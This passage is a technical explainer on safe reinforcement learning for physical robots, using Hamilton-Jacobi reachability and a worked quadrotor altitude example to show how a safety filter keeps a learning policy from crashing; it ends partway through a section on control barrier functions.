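# Safe reinforcement learning on physical robots with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and Bayesian safety updates

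## What can go wrong when a robot learns by trial and error?

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how a machine can improve its behaviour by trial and error without doing unacceptable damage. On a physical robot, the damage is usually a collision. A drone that hits the floor may break its rotors or injure someone, and at the very least it stops collecting the data it needs to learn. One line of work combines two older tools to prevent this. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, computes the states from which a robot can still avoid a crash even if unknown forces push it in the worst possible direction. Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, then uses the robot's measurements to correct the assumptions about those forces. Claire Tomlin's group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed most of the method between 2012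 and 2019. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of it.

In reinforcement learning, a learner, or agent, repeatedly picks an action, then observes the new situation and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Over many rounds it builds up a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. It balances this exploration against exploitation, which means using whatever has worked best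 so far. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the safety problem to exploration, since an agent still uncertain about its surroundings will sometimes choose a harmful action.

The Berkeley method describes the same loop in control engineering terms. The state $x$ is the list of numbers that describe the robot at one moment. The control input $u$ is whatever the robot can command, such as motor thrust. A dynamics model is an equation for how the state changes under a given input. No model is exact, so Fisac and colleagues add a disturbance $d(x)$, the difference between the model and the robot's real motion at state $x$. They treat it as an unknown function of the state alone, so it is the same whenever the robot returns to the same state. The constraint set $K$ contains every state that is not a failure.

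### A quadrotor that moves only up and down

Their test vehicle is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. A separate on-board controller holds it steady sideways, which leaves two numbers to worry about: altitude $x_1$ and vertical velocity $x_2$. The model is

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x),$$

where a dot means rate of change. Altitude changes at the rate given by the velocity. Velocity changes with thrust, gravity and the unknown part. The thrust command $u$ runs from 0 (no thrust) to 1 (full thrust), gravity is $g = -9.8$ m/s², and the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ convert the command into an acceleration. Fisac and colleagues found the two constants on the ground, using a scale to see how much of the vehicle's weight disappeared at different thrust commands. Whatever that simple procedure misses ends up in $d(x)$. The floor is at 0 m and the ceiling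 at 2.8 m, so $K$ is every state with an altitude between the two. It puts no limit on velocity.

The learning policy here is very simple. It computes a thrust command as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance from the target altitude and the current velocity, and it learns by adjusting the weights. If the weights all start at zero, the thrust command is zero too, and the vehicle drops. If we ignore $k_0$ and $d$, a fall from 1.5 m takes about 0.55 seconds and ends at 5.4 m/s. Without protection, the algorithm would collect only half a second of data, all from the fall. One of the Berkeley flights began this way, with a safety layer to catch the vehicle.

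### Why a penalty comes too late

Penalizing crashes in the reward, for example by subtracting 1,000 points whenever the vehicle touches the floor, teaches the agent to avoid them only after it has crashed. This is fine in a video game or simulator, where the first thousand crashes just provide data, but on hardware the first crash may end the experiment.

A designer can soften this by also penalising low altitude or fast descent, so that the agent gets some warning before the impact. The untrained agent still has only half a second to discover which change of weights produces more thrust. By the time the penalty is large, it may be too late to avoid the crash. At 0.3 m above the floor, the quadrotor in the example is falling at about 4.8 m/s. It is still inside $K$, but stopping in time would take a net upward acceleration of roughly 39 m/s², which is four times gravity on top of the thrust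 needed to hover. A crash penalty does not identify the states that matter, which are those from which some control can keep the vehicle in $K$ for ever (the safe set).

The problem persists after training. The agent maximises an *expected* sum of rewards, and a 1,000-point penalty with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring reduces that sum by only 0.1 points. If skimming the floor adds more than 0.1 points, it is the better policy. Könighofer and colleagues note that penalties give no guarantee even when the agent has stopped exploring and only takes the actions it rates best. They sort the remedies into three families: reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions as they are about to be executed. They credit blocking, the family that includes the Berkeley method, with formal guarantees.

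### Pilots, test tracks and nets

Roboticists had met this problem well before 2012, and mostly dealt with it by arranging the surroundings so that a failure would be tolerable. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) wanted a competition-class model helicopter to perform flips and rolls. The leading exploration algorithms of the time deliberately sought out poorly modelled states, which they wrote would "invariably lead to crashes" on a helicopter. So they dropped exploration and fitted a model to recorded flights by a human pilot. They used the model to compute a controller that worked in simulation, then tried it on the real helicopter. If it did poorly, they added the new flight data to the model and repeated the process, which took at most three rounds. Fisac and colleagues note that a trained pilot could also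 take over by remote control at any time.

The other workarounds relied more on physical space and barriers. Zico Kolter and collaborators used an empty test track to teach a Stanford car to reverse at up to 25 miles per hour, brake, and skid through 180 degrees into a parking spot, as described in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Car Learns to Powerslide Into Parking Spot*. At ETH Zurich, Lupashin, Schöllig and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Learning Strategy for High-Speed Quadrocopter Multi-Flips*, worked in a 10 × 10 × 10 m space with protective nets. They needed the room because a triple flip that returned exactly to its starting point in their model left the real quadrotor about 2 m too low on the first attempt. They show the corrected manoeuvre after 69 learning iterations.

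These precautions all worked where they were used, but Fisac and colleagues object that handing control to a pilot is a notorious cause of accidents and that none of the precautions carries over well to other settings. In the half-second fall, for example, a standby pilot would have to notice the drop, decide what to do and act before it ended. Nets and empty tracks suit a robot whose owner controls everything around it, which isn't true of a delivery drone flying over a street.

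### Crashing in simulation first

To avoid damage from crashes, robots today usually do their trial and error in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and credits this kind of training with a key role in quadrotor controllers that beat human champions at drone racing. According to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), most existing systems learn entirely in a simulator or from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls large-scale random exploration in the physical world generally impractical. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports walking policies that transferred from simulation to a real quadruped with no further training, and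 leaves continued learning on the robot to future work. Even methods meant to make training on real robots safer may be tested only in simulation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) has so far reduced falls only in simulated training, and the paper states that the method replaces neither emergency stops nor human supervision.

A physical robot can learn to walk from scratch if it is built to withstand the process. In the best recent demonstration, *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2 kg four-legged robot that learns to walk from its own experience in about an hour. They tested two quite different algorithms, running five 80-minute trials of each. They cut the initial phase of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot. A leg still broke during one experiment, and during development the feet wore through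 until the team fitted them with rubbery socks. The robot survives exploration because it has oversized motors, its joints are limited so that it cannot hit itself, and it can keep walking after rolling onto its back. A quadrotor that rolls onto its back at 1.5 m has no equivalent safeguard.

Training in a simulator until the policy is good does not solve the problem, partly because the simulator is itself a model, with its own disturbance. Aljalbout and colleagues describe what simulators leave out or simplify, such as turbulence, friction that varies from place to place, and wear on parts. On a flying robot, for example, the battery's voltage drops under load and with age, so the motors deliver less power than they did when the policy was trained. This shortfall matters most when the robot is working at its limit.

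Training in simulation can also produce policies that exploit the simulator's errors, because the learning algorithm can't distinguish reward earned that way from reward earned through skill. Lupu and colleagues saw early policies earn high rewards by jittering the feet very fast, which slid the simulated robot forward but not the real one. After they fixed the simulation, every policy they transferred to the robot could walk, but the ranking changed, and the policy that scored best in simulation came sixth. This makes it hard to rely on simulation for safety testing, because a simulator that can't reliably predict which of two policies walks faster probably can't be trusted to predict which one crashes.

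A competent policy can get worse if it keeps learning after the transfer from simulation to a real robot. Many algorithms keep a critic, a learned estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. A critic trained in simulation can be wrong about the real robot, and where it overrates an action, the policy shifts towards that action. This takes the robot into states where the critic's estimates are even less reliable, so the errors grow. This is the "downward spiral" that As and colleagues analyse. From more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a quadruped and a small race car, they worked out settings that prevent it, chiefly keeping old data in use and updating the policy less often than the critic. Their results concern average reward, though, and the settings don't rule out a single disastrous action.

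### Three requirements and a dilemma

The robot therefore needs a safeguard between the learning algorithm and the motors. Fisac and colleagues set three requirements for it. The first is high confidence, meaning that the robot should stay safe with high probability, given the available knowledge about it and its surroundings. The second is modularity, meaning that the safeguard should work with any unmodified learning algorithm, including one that starts with every weight at zero. The third is minimal intervention, meaning that the safeguard should interfere only when strictly necessary for safety and return control as soon as possible.

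Each requirement is easy to meet if one gives up another. For example, a quadrotor can stay safe by never taking off, but then it can't learn to fly. An early method, Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning, gave solid guarantees by letting the agent only switch between controllers prepared in advance. According to the Berkeley group, this constrained the agent's behaviour substantially.

Meeting all three at once depends on knowing how the robot will move, which is difficult because the disturbance $d(x)$ is unknown. The safety analysis therefore has to assume a bound $D(x)$, the set of values the disturbance can take at state $x$, and nearly everything else depends on this choice. For the quadrotor, a first guess might be a range from −1.5 to +1.5 m/s².

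Some invented but plausible numbers show how. Suppose that full thrust, with no disturbance, gives the vehicle a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s², and that it is descending at 2 m/s. The distance it needs to stop is the speed squared divided by twice the braking acceleration:

- If the designer assumes no disturbance at all, the vehicle needs 0.4 m.
- With a bound of ±1.5 m/s², the worst case leaves 3.5 m/s² for braking, and the distance grows to 0.57 m.
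- With a bound of ±4 m/s², only 1 m/s² is left, and the vehicle needs 2 m, in a room 2.8 m high.
- At ±5 m/s² or more, full thrust cannot be sure of stopping the descent, and no state in the room counts as safe.

So a wide bound on the disturbance shrinks the region where the agent can learn. The agent may never practise near the floor, even if the true disturbance there is tiny.

A narrow bound on the disturbance leaves the vehicle more space to fly in, but it relies on an assumption that may be false. Suppose the designer chooses ±1.5 m/s² and the safety layer applies full thrust 0.57 m above the floor, but the real disturbance is a downward push of 3 m/s². The vehicle then brakes at only 2 m/s² and needs 1 m to stop, so it hits the floor at about 1.3 m/s even though every calculation was carried out correctly. Könighofer and colleagues state that the guarantee of any blocking method is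 always relative to the model, so the method cannot avoid a danger that the model leaves out.

A bound fixed before the first flight avoids this problem only if the designer is both cautious and lucky. Fisac and colleagues conclude that safety and learning depend on each other. The robot needs protection in order to learn, and that protection relies on what the robot learns about its own motion, first to set the bound and then to detect when the bound no longer holds.

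## How does reachability analysis find the states from which a crash can still be avoided?

Even with a correct disturbance bound $D(x)$, the designer still has to sort the quadrotor's states into those from which some sequence of thrust commands prevents a crash and those from which none does. Simulation can't settle this, because each run follows a single trajectory, and a falling vehicle has infinitely many possible futures, one for every combination of thrust commands and disturbances. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, covered them all in one calculation. They treated safety as a game against an opponent who controls the disturbance, and proved that the solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi equation separates the two kinds of state. The Berkeley learning method builds on their formulation.

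### Scoring a flight by its worst moment

The calculation starts from a number for how far a state is from failure. The margin function $l(x)$ is zero or more inside the constraint set $K$ and negative outside it. For the quadrotor, the natural choice is the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer:

$$l(x) = \min\{x_1,\; 2.8 - x_1\}.$$

The margin is 0.3 m at an altitude of 0.3 m and 0.1 m at 2.7 m. Fisac and colleagues require only that $l$ not change abruptly between nearby states, and distance to the edge of $K$ always meets that condition.

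This margin depends on altitude alone, so at a given altitude it is the same for a hovering vehicle and one that will hit the floor a tenth of a second later. To account for what happens next, the analysis scores a whole flight by the smallest value of $l$ it reaches. A flight that dips to 0.2 m and recovers scores at most 0.2, and any flight that goes through the floor has a negative score. Unlike a sum of rewards, this minimum can't be raised by anything that happens before or after a crash.

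Now two players choose the flight together. The controller picks the thrust at every moment and wants a high score. An imaginary opponent picks the disturbance, from within $D(x)$, and wants a low one. Mathematicians call this a differential game, because the players act continuously and a differential equation turns their choices into motion. The safety function $V(x)$ is the score when both play as well as possible from state $x$:

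$$V(x) = \inf_{\beta}\; \sup_{u(\cdot)}\; \inf_{t \ge 0}\; l(\xi(t)).$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the state at time $t$ of a flight that starts at $x$, $u(\cdot)$ is the controller's sequence of thrust commands, and $\beta$ is the opponent's strategy, a rule for choosing the disturbance in response to the thrust. The symbols inf and sup stand for minimum and maximum, but also cover cases where a player can get as close as desired to the best result without reaching it.

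The safe set is every state with $V(x) \ge 0$. From these states, the controller can keep the vehicle between floor and ceiling forever, whatever the opponent does. From any other state, the opponent can force a crash. Fisac and colleagues also describe the safe set as the largest robust controlled invariant set inside $K$, meaning the largest set of states in $K$ that some control policy can keep the robot inside despite every disturbance in the bound. Many papers, including the one by Mitchell and colleagues, instead compute the complement of the safe set, called the backward reachable set.

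Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the smallest margin is easier to compute with than a yes-or-no answer to whether the robot crashes. The margin varies continuously from state to state, and we can still tell from its sign whether the robot crashes.

### The opponent's advantage

The outcome of the game can depend on what each player knows. Here the opponent uses a nonanticipative strategy, which means that at each instant it sees the controller's current thrust before choosing the disturbance, but doesn't know future thrust.

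The analysis lets the disturbance respond to the controller's choice of thrust, although a real disturbance such as a draught doesn't do this. Bansal and colleagues explain that this advantage covers every case: one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen thrust. If the vehicle survives the worst disturbance every time, it survives the others too.

Mitchell and colleagues gave the opponent a small advantage because any resulting error can only make the unsafe set too large, which is the safe direction. They considered three alternatives. Having both players commit to complete plans in advance would misrepresent a real controller, which reacts to what it measures. Letting the opponent know the controller's entire future would give it knowledge that no physical disturbance has. Letting both players react only to the current state would be closest to the truth,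 but it is hard to turn into an equation.

This caution does not change the result for the quadrotor, because its model adds thrust and disturbance together. The worst disturbance for a falling vehicle is therefore the strongest downward push, whatever the thrust. The order of moves would matter if, for example, the force were the product of a control and a disturbance, each either +1 or −1, because whichever was chosen second would determine the force's direction.

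The game also makes a more restrictive pessimistic assumption, that the opponent may switch the disturbance from one extreme to the other at any moment. In the Berkeley model, the real $d(x)$ is a fixed function of the state. *Provably Correct Learning* (Akametalu, 2017) lists sources of this disturbance such as an uncertain payload, whose weight stays constant during flight, and ground effect, the change in lift close to the floor. Mitchell and colleagues concede that their treatment may be excessively pessimistic for quantities that stay constant or drift slowly.

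### A stopping distance worked out by hand

This vehicle is simple enough that we can find $V$ by hand. We use the same illustrative numbers as before, with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², so full thrust brakes a fall at 3.5 m/s² in the worst case. We consider only the floor, so $l(x) = x_1$.

If the vehicle is rising or hovering, the controller can keep it from ever going lower, and the smallest future margin is the present altitude. If it is falling, the best the controller can do is apply full thrust at once, and the worst the opponent can do is push down at 1.5 m/s² all the way. The vehicle then descends by its speed squared divided by twice 3.5 before it stops. So

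$$V(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 0,\\[4pt] x_1 - \dfrac{x_2^2}{2 \times 3.5} & \text{if } x_2 < 0.\end{cases}$$

When the vehicle is at 1.5 m and falling at 3 m/s, it needs 1.29 m to stop, so $V$ is 0.21 m and the state is safe. At the same altitude and 3.5 m/s, it needs 1.75 m, so $V$ is −0.25 m and the state is unsafe. The highest safe falling speed at 1.5 m is about 3.2 m/s. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) derives the same formula for a robot driving towards a wall.

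The boundary can be plotted with velocity on the horizontal axis, negative for falling and positive for rising, and altitude on the vertical axis. It runs flat along the floor for positive velocities and curves upward to the left of zero as half a parabola. Its height is 0.14 m for a fall of 1 m/s, 0.57 m for 2 m/s, 1.29 m for 3 m/s and 2.29 m for 4 m/s. Every state on or above the boundary is safe. In the states between the parabola and the floor, the vehicle is still in the air, and still in $K$, but the controller can no longer guarantee stopping it before it hits the floor.

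"Unsafe" here means that some disturbance within the bound would cause a crash whatever the thrust command. A crash isn't certain, because with no disturbance the vehicle falling at 3.5 m/s would brake at 5 m/s² and stop with 0.28 m to spare.

The parabola also shows that an untrained policy leaves little time to prevent a crash. In the half-second fall from 1.5 m, the vehicle crosses the parabola after about 0.28 seconds, at an altitude of 1.1 m.

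Adding the ceiling bounds the safe region from above. With the motors off, gravity slows a rising vehicle at 9.8 m/s², or 8.3 m/s² if the opponent pushes up. A vehicle rising at 3 m/s then needs 0.54 m of clearance to stop before it hits the ceiling. This limit forms a second, flatter parabola that bends down from the ceiling to the right. The opponent can push with the same 1.5 m/s² in both directions, but gravity helps the controller stop a rise, so the vehicle can safely rise much faster than it can fall.

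### The equation behind V

A robot with more complicated motion has no such formula, and the general method is to work backwards in time. Suppose that the game ends at a fixed time $T$, and let $V(x,t)$ be the smallest margin between time $t$ and the end. At the end no future is left, so the smallest margin is the present one:

$$V(x,T) = l(x).$$

A short time $\Delta t$ earlier, the smallest margin is either the one the robot has now or the smallest one still to come, whichever is less. The second of these depends on where the players send the robot:

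$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\, l(x),\;\; \max_{u}\,\min_{d \in D(x)} V\big(x + \Delta t\, f(x,u,d),\; t+\Delta t\big) \Big\},$$

where $f(x,u,d)$ is the right-hand side of the dynamics model, the rate at which each state variable changes. As $\Delta t$ shrinks towards zero, this rule turns into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

$$\min\Big\{\, l(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}(x,t) + \max_{u}\,\min_{d \in D(x)} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}(x,t)\, f(x,u,d) \Big\} = 0.$$

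The first term, $l(x) - V(x,t)$, is the current margin minus the smallest margin from now on. It can't be negative, because "from now on" includes the present. It is zero when the current margin is the smallest, as it is for a vehicle climbing away from the floor.

The second term is the rate at which $V$ changes along the flight when both players choose their best moves. $\partial V/\partial t$ is the part due to time passing, and the gradient, $\partial V/\partial x$, lists how strongly $V$ responds to each state variable. The second term is zero while the worst moment still lies ahead, because optimal play has already fixed how bad that moment will be, and flying towards it doesn't change that. The equation requires the smaller of the two terms to be zero, so at every state the worst moment is either now or still to come.

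The hand-made formula for the quadrotor passes this test. It doesn't depend on time, so $\partial V/\partial t$ is zero. For a falling vehicle, $V$ responds to altitude with strength 1 and to velocity with strength $-2x_2/7$, which is positive because $x_2$ is negative. Under full thrust and the strongest downward push, the second term is

$$1 \cdot x_2 + \left(-\tfrac{2x_2}{7}\right)\cdot 3.5 = x_2 - x_2 = 0.$$

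While braking, the vehicle loses altitude exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks. When the vehicle is rising, $V$ equals $l$, so the first term is zero and the second is the climb rate, which is not negative.

The same calculation shows how $V$ changes under any other command. At 3 m/s with the motors off and no disturbance, $V$ drops by 11.4 m per second, so the 0.21 m margin at 1.5 m would be gone in about 0.02 seconds.

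The safe policy $\kappa^*$ comes straight out of the second term. It is the control that achieves the maximum there:

$$\kappa^*(x) = \arg\max_{u}\,\min_{d \in D(x)} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}(x)\, f(x,u,d).$$

The safe policy raises $V$ as fast as possible, or lowers it as little as possible, under the worst disturbance within the bound. On the quadrotor, thrust directly affects only the velocity, so the safe command is full thrust if more upward velocity would raise $V$ and zero thrust if it would lower $V$. Where velocity makes no difference to $V$, all commands are equally good, so the designer may pick any. The *FAQs* teaching page from Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab applies the same kind of sign check to two vehicles that each choose a turning rate and an acceleration.

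Mitchell and colleagues reached their equation by a different route. They had to work around a limit of the standard theory, which covered games scored only at the final moment. In such a game, the controller could fly the vehicle through the floor, bring it back up before time ran out, and count as safe. They prevented this by letting the opponent freeze the motion at any moment, so that a vehicle that had failed would stay failed. They then proved that the sign of the solution identifies exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. One earlier method had produced solutions with jumps, which computers handle badly, and another was unsound for some problems with non-convex sets. The version with two terms inside a minimum, which Fisac and colleagues solve, is still standard. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) also starts from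 it, but measures time as the time remaining, which flips the sign of the time derivative.

$V$ usually has kinks, where it has no gradient. The margin function already has one at 1.4 m, where the nearest danger changes from the floor to the ceiling. Mathematicians therefore look for a "viscosity solution", a generalised solution that remains well defined at kinks.

### Why a longer horizon stops mattering

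A robot should stay safe forever, not just until $T$. Extending the horizon adds moments to the flight, and a minimum over more moments can only stay the same or fall. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, bound the margin function above and below. Since $V$ never rises as the horizon grows and can't fall below the lower bound, it must converge. They use this argument for a variant of the game that gives less weight to distant margins, but it also holds for the ordinary version.

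The quadrotor settles quickly. From 3 m/s it needs at most 0.86 seconds to stop, and after that the controller can hold it up indefinitely. A horizon of one second gives the same $V$ at that state as a horizon of one hour. Once $V$ no longer depends on time, $\partial V/\partial t$ vanishes and the equation becomes

$$\min\Big\{\, l(x) - V(x),\;\; \max_{u}\,\min_{d \in D(x)} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}(x)\, f(x,u,d) \Big\} = 0.$$

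Fisac and colleagues require that a safe set exist. In the example, none exists once the bound exceeds ±5 m/s². Each extra second of horizon then lets the vehicle sink further, until $V$ reaches the cap at a negative value everywhere.

### The calculation on a grid

A computer can't store $V$ at infinitely many states, so it covers the state space with a grid. For the quadrotor this is a table with altitude along one side and velocity along the other. The simplest procedure, which Akametalu and colleagues set out, follows the backward rule almost literally:

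1. Fill in every grid point with its present margin, $l(x)$.
2. At each point, try the available controls and disturbances, and work out where each pair would take the robot in one short time step.
3. Read off the current value of $V$ at each of those places. They usually fall between grid points, so the computer takes a weighted average of the neighbours.
4. Take the best value the controller can secure against the worst disturbance, and compare it with $l(x)$. The smaller of the two is the new value.
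5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 over the whole grid until the numbers stop changing.

The example below uses the two states from the hand calculation, with a deliberately coarse time step of 0.1 seconds. It includes only the floor and no averaging error. Both vehicles start at 1.5 m.

| Sweeps completed | $V$ when falling at 3 m/s | $V$ when falling at 3.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
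| 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| 12 | 0.06 | −0.43 |

Each sweep extends the players' lookahead by a tenth of a second. The danger at 3.5 m/s first appears at the sixth sweep, when a predicted impact first propagates back to the starting state. Both values then settle, as the long-horizon argument implies. Their signs agree with the hand calculation, but the values are about 0.15 to 0.18 m too low because the coarse step holds the speed constant for a tenth of a second while the vehicle is slowing down. A step of 0.01 seconds would give 0.20 m for the slower fall, close to the exact 0.21 m.

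The first step of the procedure is necessary because the result depends on the table's starting values. If every entry started at −10, lower than any margin on the grid, looking ahead from any point would also give −10. The updates would then never change the table, and no state would ever count as safe. Akametalu and colleagues designed their discounted variant to remove this restriction, so that an old solution can serve as the starting point for a new one.

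They tested the method on a point mass that, like the quadrotor, has a position and velocity and limited acceleration. The exact safe set for this system has a known formula. On a grid with 161 points in each direction, the sweeps took 1.5 seconds on a 2016 laptop when they compared only the two extreme accelerations, and 65 seconds when they compared 500 levels. The sign check saves time here because the best command for such a system is always one of the extremes.

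Fisac and colleagues used a more refined version of this procedure, with Mitchell's Level Set Toolbox for MATLAB. A level set is the set of all states where $V$ has the same value. Level-set methods represent a boundary as the place where a smoothly varying function crosses zero. If $V$ is −0.09 at 1.2 m and +0.01 at 1.3 m, the boundary lies near 1.29 m, between the two grid points. A table that only marked each point safe or unsafe would show that the boundary was somewhere between 1.2 m and 1.3 m, but not where.

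These methods estimate the gradient of $V$ at each point from neighbouring values and put it into the equation, rather than trying out individual moves. The gradient formula gives less weight to neighbours on the far side of a kink, so the kink stays sharp. A little artificial smoothing keeps the calculation stable, and a limit on the time step stops information from skipping over grid cells. After each step, the computer caps $V$ at $l(x)$, which enforces the first term of the inequality.

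Mitchell and colleagues tested the method's accuracy on a two-vehicle pursuit game with three state variables, comparing the computed boundary with about 240,000 points on the true one. The average error was under 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. They also ran the calculation on about 1,600 cases from the air traffic centre in Oakland, California. It detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

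These are good results, but the computed boundary can err in either direction. The toolbox aims for the most accurate boundary, not a guaranteed cautious one, so a computed safe set may include a thin layer of unsafe states. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that rival methods from viability theory could already guarantee the direction of the error. However, those methods located the boundary only to the nearest grid cell and gave no information about states outside the reachable set. A safety filter needs that information because the robot flies in the states outside the unsafe set.

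Once the values stop changing, the computer stores $V$ and the safe policy in two look-up tables. In flight, the robot measures its altitude and velocity and looks up both entries, which takes the same short time at every state. According to Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, robots have historically flown with tables computed beforehand, which took minutes to hours. Their solver is fast enough to run inside the control loop for two to four state variables, though the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

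### Why every level of V can hold the robot in

The safe set is the region where $V$ is at least zero. The table also gives a superlevel set for any number $\alpha \ge 0$, which contains all the states with $V(x) \ge \alpha$. Fisac and colleagues prove that each of these sets is robust controlled invariant.

Their argument starts from the equation for the settled $V$. The smaller of its two terms is zero, so neither is negative. In particular,

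$$\max_{u}\,\min_{d \in D(x)} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}(x)\, f(x,u,d) \ge 0.$$

At every state, then, some control keeps $V$ from falling under any disturbance within the bound, and the safe policy picks such a control. Suppose the robot starts with $V$ above $\alpha$. Its state changes continuously, so it can leave the set only by passing through a state where $V$ equals $\alpha$. If the safe policy takes over there, $V$ can't drop any further, and the robot stays in the set. While $V$ is above $\alpha$, the robot may use any control.

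The weak point in this argument is that $V$ has no gradient at kinks. Fisac and colleagues rely on the fact that $V$ has a gradient almost everywhere, while *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* treats the missing gradients as a restriction on what one can conclude from $V$. The definition of the game gives an argument that doesn't need gradients. If $V(x) \ge \alpha$, the controller can keep the margin at $\alpha$ or more forever. To do so, it must keep the robot out of states with $V$ below $\alpha$, because from any such state the opponent could force the margin below $\alpha$.

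For the quadrotor, the lower edge of the set for $\alpha = 0.2$ m is the same parabola moved up by 0.2 m, as if the floor were 0.2 m higher. A falling vehicle that reaches this edge and applies full thrust against the worst disturbance follows the curve down and stops 0.2 m above the real floor. Under a milder disturbance, it stops higher. The superlevel sets are nested, from the full safe set inwards to a hover in the middle of the room. The inner sets give the robot somewhere to retreat to if the disturbance bound proves wrong near the edge.

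## How does the safety filter work around any learning algorithm, and does it slow learning?

The safety function $V$ and the safe policy $\kappa^*$ are ready before the robot has learned anything. To let it learn, Fisac and colleagues place one rule between the learning policy, $\kappa_l$, and the motors:

$$\kappa(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa_l(x) & \text{if } V(x) > 0,\\[2pt] \kappa^*(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

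Where $V$ is positive, the filter sends the learning policy's command to the motors unchanged. Everywhere else, it sends the safe policy's command instead. This rule doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, so the learning policy can be a neural network or a weighted sum of four features, and the algorithm can update it during flight. The rule works with even a useless policy. For example, if the learning policy cuts the motors in mid-air, the quadrotor falls to the edge of the safe set, and then the safe policy commands full thrust.

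In continuous time, the safe policy acts early enough if it takes over when $V$ reaches zero. The vehicle can leave the safe set only through a state where $V$ is zero, and there the safe policy keeps $V$ from falling further. If the disturbance bound is right, taking over earlier would restrict the learner more without adding safety.

### Why a real controller needs a margin

A digital controller checks $V$ only at intervals and holds its command in between. In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues flew a quadrotor for *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, controlling its altitude at 30 Hz, or once every 33 milliseconds. At that rate, the state can cross the boundary between checks, before the switching rule acts.

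The fall from 1.5 m shows how this works, using the same illustrative numbers as before. At the check 0.27 seconds into the fall, $V$ is still 0.18 m, so the learning policy keeps control and the motors stay off. At the next check, at 0.30 seconds, $V$ is −0.18 m, and the vehicle is 1.06 m up and falling at 2.9 m/s. Full thrust would still stop it 0.2 m above the floor if there were no disturbance, but under the worst disturbance in the bound it would hit the floor at 1.1 m/s.

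One remedy is to switch at a small positive value of $V$ instead of at zero. This threshold must be at least as large as the most $V$ can drop in one control period, with the motors off and the worst disturbance. For this vehicle the drop is 0.03 m from a hover, 0.17 m from a fall of 1 m/s, 0.31 m from 2 m/s and 0.45 m from 3 m/s, so a threshold of 0.45 m would cover every fall up to 3 m/s. The previous section's result on superlevel sets justifies using the higher threshold, but it also stops the vehicle from hovering at 0.3 m, which is safe.

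The other remedy is to check where the proposed command would lead. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a switching filter of this kind as a baseline. The filter passes a command only if $V$ will still be zero or more at the next time step under every disturbance in the bound. In the example, this check fails at 0.27 seconds, when one more period with the motors off could take $V$ to −0.22 m. The filter then commands full thrust, and the vehicle stops at least 0.18 m above the floor. A steady hover at 0.3 m passes the same check. The drawback is that the filter needs a model of the motion during flight, as well as the table of $V$.

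Neither remedy covers a motor that responds slowly. Akametalu and colleagues measured a time constant of 0.15 seconds between commanded and actual rotor speed, which is more than four control periods. They added rotor speed to the model as a third state variable so that $V$ accounted for the delay.

### Taking over or correcting

Full thrust may be far from what the learning policy proposed. A gentler filter would use projection, which picks the safe command closest to the proposal. Fisac and colleagues accept that this would in principle be sufficient at the boundary, where any command that keeps $V$ from falling, whatever the disturbance, is enough. They still apply the full safe action because it gives the greatest predicted increase in $V$, which is useful when the model may be wrong.

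For a falling quadrotor, the two rules give the same command at the boundary, since nothing short of full thrust keeps $V$ from falling under the worst push. The difference appears in filters that start to correct earlier. Most of these use a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is zero or more on a set of safe states and that some available command can always keep from shrinking too fast. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, write the filter as a small optimisation problem:

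$$\min_{u}\; \|u - \kappa_l(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + c\,h(x) \ge 0.$$

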